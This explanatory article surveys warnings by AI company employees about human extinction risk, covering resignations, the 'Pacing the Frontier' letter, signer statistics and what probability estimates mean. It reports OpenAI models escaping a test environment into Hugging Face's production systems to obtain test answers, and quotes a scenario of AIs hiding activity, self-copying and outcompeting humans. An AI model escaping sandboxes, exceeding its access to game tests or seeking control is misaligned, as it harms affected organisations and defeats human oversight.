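# What AI company employees say about the risk of human extinction, and what it does to public trust

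## What are these warnings, and where do they come from?

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the post alongside two similar ones, one by Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Hubinger was talking about AI that does not exist yet. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), relaying the BBC's reporting, says he called the risk from present models "low" and was worried that the technology might soon begin to improve itself.

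Scientists and executives at the companies that build the most advanced AI have given warnings like this since 2023, and many of them have kept building it.

### The companies and the speakers

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. A general model can write software, explain a contract and work on a proof, while older AI systems mostly did one job each.

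Nobody at these companies writes out the rules by which a model behaves. Engineers start with a huge network of adjustable numbers, run it over an enormous quantity of text and other data, and let an automatic procedure shift the numbers until the output improves. Further rounds of training then reinforce the behaviour they want. "We grow them more than we build them" is how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it at the Council on Foreign Relations, comparing a model to a child's developing brain. So a company knows what went into a model and can measure what comes out, but often can't tell why it gave the answer it gave. (This is odd for an engineered product, and much of the worry about control starts here.)

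The people who have spoken hold different jobs. Some train models and see early how fast capabilities are growing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon did research on training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Safety researchers like Hubinger study how models misbehave and how to prevent it, so when they say the problem is unsolved, they are describing their own work. Executives such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki know the most about their companies' plans but also have the strongest commercial interests.

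Former employees make up the rest, though some still have ties to AI companies. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and signed an open letter in July 2026 as an Anthropic employee. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also left in 2024, signed the same letter as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment work at OpenAI, returned in September 2026 to join its board and safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who has left one frontier company may well work for a competitor, so it is worth checking where they work now before treating them as an outsider.

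### What the words mean

*Extinction risk* is the probability that AI leads to the death of all humans. It is narrower than the risk of catastrophe, which could kill millions of people but leave billions alive, and narrower than the risk of losing control of AI, which people might survive. Researchers often use the slang term "p(doom)", for "probability of doom". Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean any very bad outcome, including humans using AI as a weapon.

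*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though some writers reserve the term for AI that exceeds all of humanity combined. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

*Self-improving AI* is AI that does the research needed to build a more capable AI. The technical name is recursive self-improvement, because the improved system can then do the same again. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI might be close to the point where systems design and build their successors with little human input, Scientific American reported. No company had announced a working version by September, according to SiliconANGLE, though both Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI to automate parts of model development. Self-improvement is better thought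 of as a matter of degree, depending on how much of the work AI does.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a September post quoted by Nolan that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

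That remark comes from the signatories' comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter from employees of several companies, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). *Pacing* means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, which includes slowing it or, at the extreme, pausing it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz says this allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about whether the time to slow down had come. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Someone who favours pacing may therefore want companies to slow down now, or may only want the tools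 to be built.

### The argument in outline

The speakers' argument is roughly that AI companies are close to automating AI research. Once AI does that research, each model will help make the next, so progress will speed up and capabilities may exceed what people can follow or check. Nobody has a proven method for aligning such a system, and a model more capable than its testers might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. A careful developer would wait for better methods, but a company that waits alone lets a competitor take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the game theory problem in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had agreed to stop. Countries face the same pressure. On this reasoning, development continues until someone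 builds a superintelligence whose aims nobody properly chose or can correct.

The speakers tend to say least about how losing control of AI would lead to human extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, describes one way it could happen in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted. In his scenario, AIs learn to hide their activity and copy themselves, then develop their own technology. They come to run automated factories that build robots and more factories. Eventually, without necessarily hating anyone, the AIs cover the continents with data centres and outcompete humans for the planet.

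Christiano's warning is more guarded. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". This isn't strictly a prediction of extinction, since he wrote "most people" and not everyone. His warning carries some weight because he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

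Every step of this argument has its critics. In 2024 the AI scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun were among those who considered the fear overblown. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), they argued that AGI was still decades away, that AI could help with real threats such as climate change and pandemics, and that a fixation on extinction would produce laws that stifle innovation. The claim about timing looks weaker now. But the objection doesn't depend on it, since someone can expect superintelligence soon and still think people will manage it.

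The link about alignment is the one that the companies themselves answer. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have said that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, and both companies hope that such models will work out how to make later ones safe, Nolan reported. If that holds up, models will become safer as they become more capable, and the argument for extinction risk will be much weaker. But the same executives accept that when a more powerful model does depart from its users' intentions, the consequences can be worse, and the argument is about those departures.

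Governments could change the competition by agreement, which is why so many of the speakers talk about pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it. He objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If so, any percentage is partly a forecast of what people will decide to do.

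### The history, 2023 to 2025

Everything in this part is history, and the people concerned were looking at much weaker models than those of late 2026.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak freely about the risk (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

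The sentence gave no probability, date or remedy, which presumably helped so many people agree on it. Still, by signing it, the heads of three frontier companies endorsed the idea that AI might cause extinction, so employees who later repeated that idea were not contradicting their company's official position.

The disputes of 2024 were instead about whether OpenAI was acting on what its chief executive had signed. Sutskever and Leike led the company's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control superintelligence, and both resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. Five people familiar with the team's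 work backed his account to Fortune (2024) and said the shortage had grown worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. OpenAI defended its safety practices, as Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reported.

More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman in August that, by his count, only about 16 of about 30 staff working on the safety of future AGI remained. He said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, but he thought people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Between the May resignations and that interview, current and former employees of several companies published *A Right to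 Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter that named human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies by June 2025 over grave concerns about the technology's power. Executives had also begun to estimate the risk. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, put it as high as 20%, and Amodei put it at 10–25%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no figure but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and said that the higher it got, the more likely humanity was to rally against it.

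The best-known figure comes from a public event in Washington on 17 September 2025, where an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The question was about the destruction of humanity, but his answer was vaguer. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to include badly misused AI and threats to the systems society runs on, as well as threats to human existence. Quoting it as "Amodei says 25% extinction" therefore makes it narrower than what he said. Hinton's 10–20% has also been reported inconsistently. Axios applied it to human extinction and Lichtenberg to "AI-driven catastrophe", which are different events and should have different probabilities.

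### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about these warnings often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions: whether the speakers believe what they say, whether they are right, and whether their employers deserve trust.

Hubinger made three kinds of claim in his short post. He wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" the danger is real, which is a claim about sincerity. His figure of "more than 10%" is a claim about the world. He also made a claim about his employer, writing that "Anthropic is trying its best", though it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon shares Hubinger's belief and alarm but judges Anthropic differently. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". A reader could also decide that both men are sincere but wrong about AI.

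Some critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them. Even if this accusation of insincerity were entirely correct, the danger could still be real, because a company can exploit a true fear as easily as a false one. Amodei's favourite reply, which he gave to *Behind the Curtain*, is to ask "what if they're right?" That is a fair question, but it is about whether the danger is real, so it doesn't show that the people giving the warnings mean them.

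Employees can be sincere and still be wrong, though their inside access gives their warnings some weight. Axios argued in September that it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, since they see models the public hasn't. Seeing an unreleased model does help researchers judge how fast capabilities are advancing, and it may show them how the latest alignment methods fail. It helps much less in judging whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, since no one at the companies has seen one either.

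A warning's popularity is an even poorer guide to whether it is true. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning just as well as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

Trust is a willingness to rely on a company, based on beliefs about its ability, goodwill and honesty. These beliefs can move in opposite directions. When a senior safety researcher announces that his company has no plan for aligning the AI system it may be about to build, a listener could reasonably see the company as more honest, for letting him say so, but less competent.

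## What did employees say in 2026, and how many said it?

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement warning that AI might advance faster than humans' ability to control it. The statement did not predict extinction. A much smaller group said that AI could kill everyone, and two of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, estimated the probability.

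### An early resignation

On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted his resignation letter on X, where it drew about a million views, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*. His work had included defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for a fast-moving organisation to act according to its stated values.

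Sharma, a senior safety researcher who left in alarm, wrote that "the world is in peril", though "not just from AI, or bioweapons". He blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", which Gizmodo noted he explained only in a footnote about a "poly-crisis". It would be a stretch to count him among the people who predicted that AI will kill everyone.

### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on Tuesday 28 July. Its signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that society may need more time, but that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

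That request concerns only AI that does AI research. It is a request for tools, not yet for anyone to pause or slow down.

The statement also never mentions extinction. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, Nate Soares complained of "softpedaling". He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories would privately mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because he thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. If they are right, the number of signatures doesn't measure how many signatories fear extinction.

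The timing helped, because days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of an internal test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the incident "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment beside his signature.

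### Who signed, and what share of the staff they were

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the public list saved on the day it came out. The list has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, showing only their employer. Seventy signatories left a public comment.

Many of the signatories are senior. Anthropic's include Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's include its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Mowshowitz thought xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

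The count kept rising, but more slowly. It was 1,224 on 29 July, when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. In September, Nolan still put it at "more than 1,300".

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask calculated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprinted the results.

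| Company | First-day signers (akrolsmir) | Signers that evening (Trask) | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

These are rough estimates, because people choose what to put on LinkedIn and a text search also picks up company names in people's comments. The Google row is even less reliable. Its signers include people from Google Cloud and other parts of Google, but its workforce figure of 10,219 is far too small for all of Google and is presumably an estimate for DeepMind alone. If so, DeepMind's true share is probably lower than 1.9%.

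About 4% of employees across the three companies signed the statement. The other 96% can't be counted as disagreeing, since some will never have seen it and others may have worried about their jobs. Nor are the signatories representative of the staff. Mowshowitz had the impression that the organisers concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees, which fits Anthropic's reputation for attracting people who worry about AI. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which must have made it easier for his staff to do the same.

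Both companies officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition" and cited its June research on self-improvement. OpenAI was more conditional, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The next day, 29 July, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported.

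### What the signers disagreed about

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan in July that he had talked to many of the signers and "they don't want a pause". That is true of some of them. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should "maintain its edge in AI" and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, signed even though he thought that pacing "could do more harm than good". He reasoned that if governments are going to try it, they should plan it first. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the pace was dangerous yet.

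Others did want a slowdown. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want one, "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, stated as fact that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans, that it has already done so on many metrics, and that nobody knows how to keep such things under control. She called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

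Hadfield and Edwards-Appell, who work for the same company, signed the same text even though they disagreed about whether there was an emergency.

None of the 70 comments contains the word "extinction". A few come close. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes "catastrophic or existential risks from AI much more likely", and an anonymous Google employee wanted a world in which their children are not "wiped out". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought that the most likely outcomes were good but that the risk of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and the concentration of power come up too. (Only about 6% of the signers commented at all, so even this is a thin guide to what the rest believed.)

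The signers were also unsure what the tools should be. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" on what pacing means. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more openness inside the United States about training and internal use of new models. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

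Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly disagreed on the day that his own chief scientist signed, saying that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, instead criticized the bosses who had signed, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop."

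### Pachocki's essay

In a blog post titled "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Monitoring here means checking what a model is doing and why.

Nolan reports that he also called the race towards self-improving AI risky. He favoured voluntary slowdowns by the companies and binding rules that might hold all of them to a more considered pace. At the same time, he repeated the industry's hope that more powerful AI will work out how to make its successors safe.

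This statement was stronger than the one he had signed in July, which called only for the option to slow down. He leads OpenAI's research, and he made the statement three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. In the passages the press quoted, he judged the pace of development but did not estimate anyone's chance of dying.

### Coxon's thread

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September. Some outlets give another day (Nolan says Monday), but Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, says Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives "late Tuesday". The copies of the posts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) are timestamped just after midnight on 9 September. That appears to be universal time, which would make it Tuesday evening in the United States.

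Coxon told Axios in an interview for *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked on pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of data) for three years, but only the last four months were at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

He said staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press and express fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, so what his colleagues said next mattered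 a great deal.

Coxon urged researchers at the companies to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like" and to call for different conditions. He also suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*.

The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which makes his accusation against the company narrower than it first sounds. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes went too far and helped to justify pushing ahead. These comments are slightly at odds with his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly", unless he meant that being in the race at all is irresponsible, as seems to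 be the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, not fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Huamani reported for the Associated Press that the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported 115 million views, which is probably the more accurate term because one person can account for several. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* notes that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the resignation when Coxon posted, so the announcement was at least partly planned. The newsletter Interconnects is written by a sceptic of the panic who thinks that "fear sells" but believes that Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come". He could have planned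 the announcement without expecting the scale of the response.

### The replies

The announcement prompted many messages inside Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Several employees then responded publicly.

**Evan Hubinger**, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's most quoted post, opening with "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Coxon had referred to the end of the decade, roughly four years away, so Hubinger's figure covers a longer period than the statement he was endorsing. When Zeteo copied the two posts, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views and Coxon's had 24.1 million.

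**Samuel Marks**, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction" and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The claim about seniority is his own impression. Senior employees did sign the July statement, which is consistent with that claim but could just as well reflect whom the organisers approached.

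**Jason Wolfe**, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, answered Hubinger a few hours later and declined to give a number: "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". But he thought that AI could go badly in several ways, and that at the current "frankly terrifying pace" humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a narrow path between them.

**Anna Wang**, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". She wrote on 9 September, also in a personal capacity, that there was "not yet a viable scientific plan" for the risks from self-improving AI.

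**Drake Thomas**, of Anthropic's technical staff, responded that evening to the suspicion that all this was marketing by saying that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". He used the 1% to show how much he cares, not to estimate the risk.

**Alex Turner**, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that "could kill everyone on the planet". He said his day job had been to think about how to stop it.

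These people add little to the July headcount, since Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Wolfe, Thomas, Pachocki and Nanda were all on the first-day list. But they did add the word that the July statement left out. Their replies are not a representative sample of employees, because Zeteo was collecting people who agreed with Coxon, and an employee who thought he was wrong had little to gain by saying so to 100 million viewers.

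Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's requests for comment on the thread. Their chief executives did speak about the larger issue that month. Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post. Reuters also reported on 28 September that Anthropic planned to warn investors, ahead of its share offering, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

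### The videos and Robinson's departure

Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". His estimate became public on 29 September, when Reuters described video testimonies from current and former employees. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, had recorded them for a project called frominside.ai. Reuters gave no time span for the estimate. In July, Nanda had said more mildly that a change of pace "may be needed" and that it was "obviously good" to have the option.

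In another of the videos, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". He thought nobody knew whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job "or maybe all dead". Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at both OpenAI and DeepMind, also took part. He was unimpressed by the companies' promises and told Reuters that their version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot". Palisade chose people who were worried for these videos.

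David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, in which he criticised how the company works. He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour that people expect of a nuclear plant. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and had led the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

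OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach as one example. Trial and error is a reasonable way to make a product safe as long as everyone survives the errors, so his argument is relevant to extinction, although the published quotations are about the company's culture and don't estimate that risk.

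OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson repeated in an NPR interview on 10 October that the "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Jan Leike made much the same charge when he left in 2024, but Robinson's job had been to write up the company's safety case at each launch.

The table lists the individual statements by date. A dash means that press accounts of the statement give no figure or no period.

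| Speaker and date (2026) | Employer | Role | Claim | Number | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, 9 February | Anthropic (resigned) | Led Safeguards Research Team | The world is in peril from several linked crises, AI among them | – | – |
| Jakub Pachocki, 6 September | OpenAI | Chief scientist | No company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed | – | "Much longer" |
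| Jacob Coxon, 8 September | Anthropic (resigned), earlier OpenAI | Pretraining researcher | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | – | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, 8 September | Anthropic | Alignment science lead | AI could kill all humans; no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Above 10% | Next decade |
| Samuel Marks, by 9 September | Anthropic | Leads Cognitive Oversight team | AI developers believe AI could cause extinction, senior staff most of all | – | – |
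| Jason Wolfe, 9 September | OpenAI | Member of technical staff | Humanity will be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at this pace | Declined to give one | – |
| Anna Wang, 9 September | Anthropic, earlier Google DeepMind | Member of technical staff | Coxon's view is common; no viable plan for self-improving AI | – | – |
| Drake Thomas, 9 September | Anthropic | Member of technical staff | The fear is real and not marketing | – | – |
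| Alex Turner, by 10 September | Google DeepMind (left in June) | Research scientist | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | – | – |
| Neel Nanda, 29 September | Google DeepMind | Research scientist | AI could lead to human extinction | At least 10% | – |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, 29 September | OpenAI | Alignment research engineer | The companies are racing blindfolded; everyone may die | – | – |
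| David Robinson, 3 October | OpenAI (resigned) | Led launch safety reports | OpenAI's culture is broken, and its method guarantees failures | – | – |

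## What does "more than 10%" mean, and how much weight should it carry?

When Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, he was expressing a degree of belief. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction this way, because there is no record of earlier civilisations building superintelligence and either surviving or dying out.

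So the figure is a degree of belief, but it is still meaningful. Someone who says 10% is claiming that extinction would surprise them about as much as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Forecasters check a person's calibration by seeing whether about a tenth of the things they called 10% likely happened. A weather forecaster can be tested this way within months, but Hubinger's estimate can't be, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to check the forecast.

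Survival wouldn't settle much either. Suppose Hubinger's figure is close to 10% and a sceptic's is 0.1%. Hubinger then gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving to 2036 and the sceptic gives it 99.9%, so ten years of survival should shift the odds in the sceptic's favour by only about a tenth.

Axios suggested that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". That is probably the best way to read Hubinger's "more than 10%", since his post contains no calculation and the phrase could mean 11% or 60%.

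### What is supposed to have a 10% chance?

Small changes in how the event is defined make a big difference. Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is broader than Hubinger's "kill all humans". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to such an event, one where humans use very powerful AI as a weapon and one where they lose control of it. Hubinger's words cover both, but his next sentence is about alignment, so he presumably had loss of control mostly in mind.

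A 2022 forecasting tournament gives some idea of how much the choice of event matters, because the same people forecast both catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts in various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events over short periods. Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the median was 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. The estimate for extinction was therefore lower than the one for catastrophe by a factor of four among the AI experts and nearly six among the superforecasters. Any comparison of Amodei's 25% chance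 of things going "really, really badly" with Hubinger's figure should allow for a similar difference.

The time span matters too. To turn a ten-year risk into a yearly one, suppose that the risk *p* is the same every year. Humanity survives the decade with probability (1 − *p*)^10, and setting that equal to 0.9 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. (It isn't exactly 1%, because each year's risk only applies if everyone survived the years before.) The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) did the same sum in the other direction for severe pandemics, where a 4% chance each year comes to 33.5% over ten. At Hubinger's rate, the risk over the four or so years to the end of the decade, which is the period Coxon wrote about, would be 4.1%. By 2100 it would be 54%.

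Assuming a constant yearly risk makes it easier to compare figures that cover different periods, but it is a poor model of what Hubinger fears. He called the risk from present models low. If the danger begins only when AI can improve itself, the yearly risk is close to zero until then and jumps afterwards. It may fall again if people get through the dangerous period with a system that works. So Hubinger is not committed to a 1.05% chance of extinction next year, and certainly not to 54% by 2100.

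Paul Christiano's warning was only about what happens if companies build superintelligence, whereas Hubinger's figure also depends on how likely anyone is to build it. Leaving aside extinction by weaker AI, the figure equals the chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade, multiplied by the chance that everyone then dies. If Hubinger thinks superintelligence is 80% likely by 2036, a total of 10% means a 12.5% chance that everyone dies if it is built. If he thinks it is only 25% likely, the same total means a 40% chance. His post is compatible with both, though they are very different views about how dangerous superintelligence is.

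After the 2022 tournament the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. (The follow-up used slightly different wording, so the comparison is rough.)

### What researchers found when they asked more people

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people answered. They asked 1,321 of these for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to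 16.2%.

Across this question and three similar ones, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so Hubinger's number is not unusual among AI researchers. But his claim is much stronger than theirs, because he was talking only about extinction, and within ten years. Most of the respondents were given no deadline and could also count a future in which humans survive but have no power.

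Only 15% of the people contacted took the survey. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people already worried about AI, paid people to take part, and found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Scientific American nevertheless ran a piece headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and the survey's organisers later complained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate their methods.

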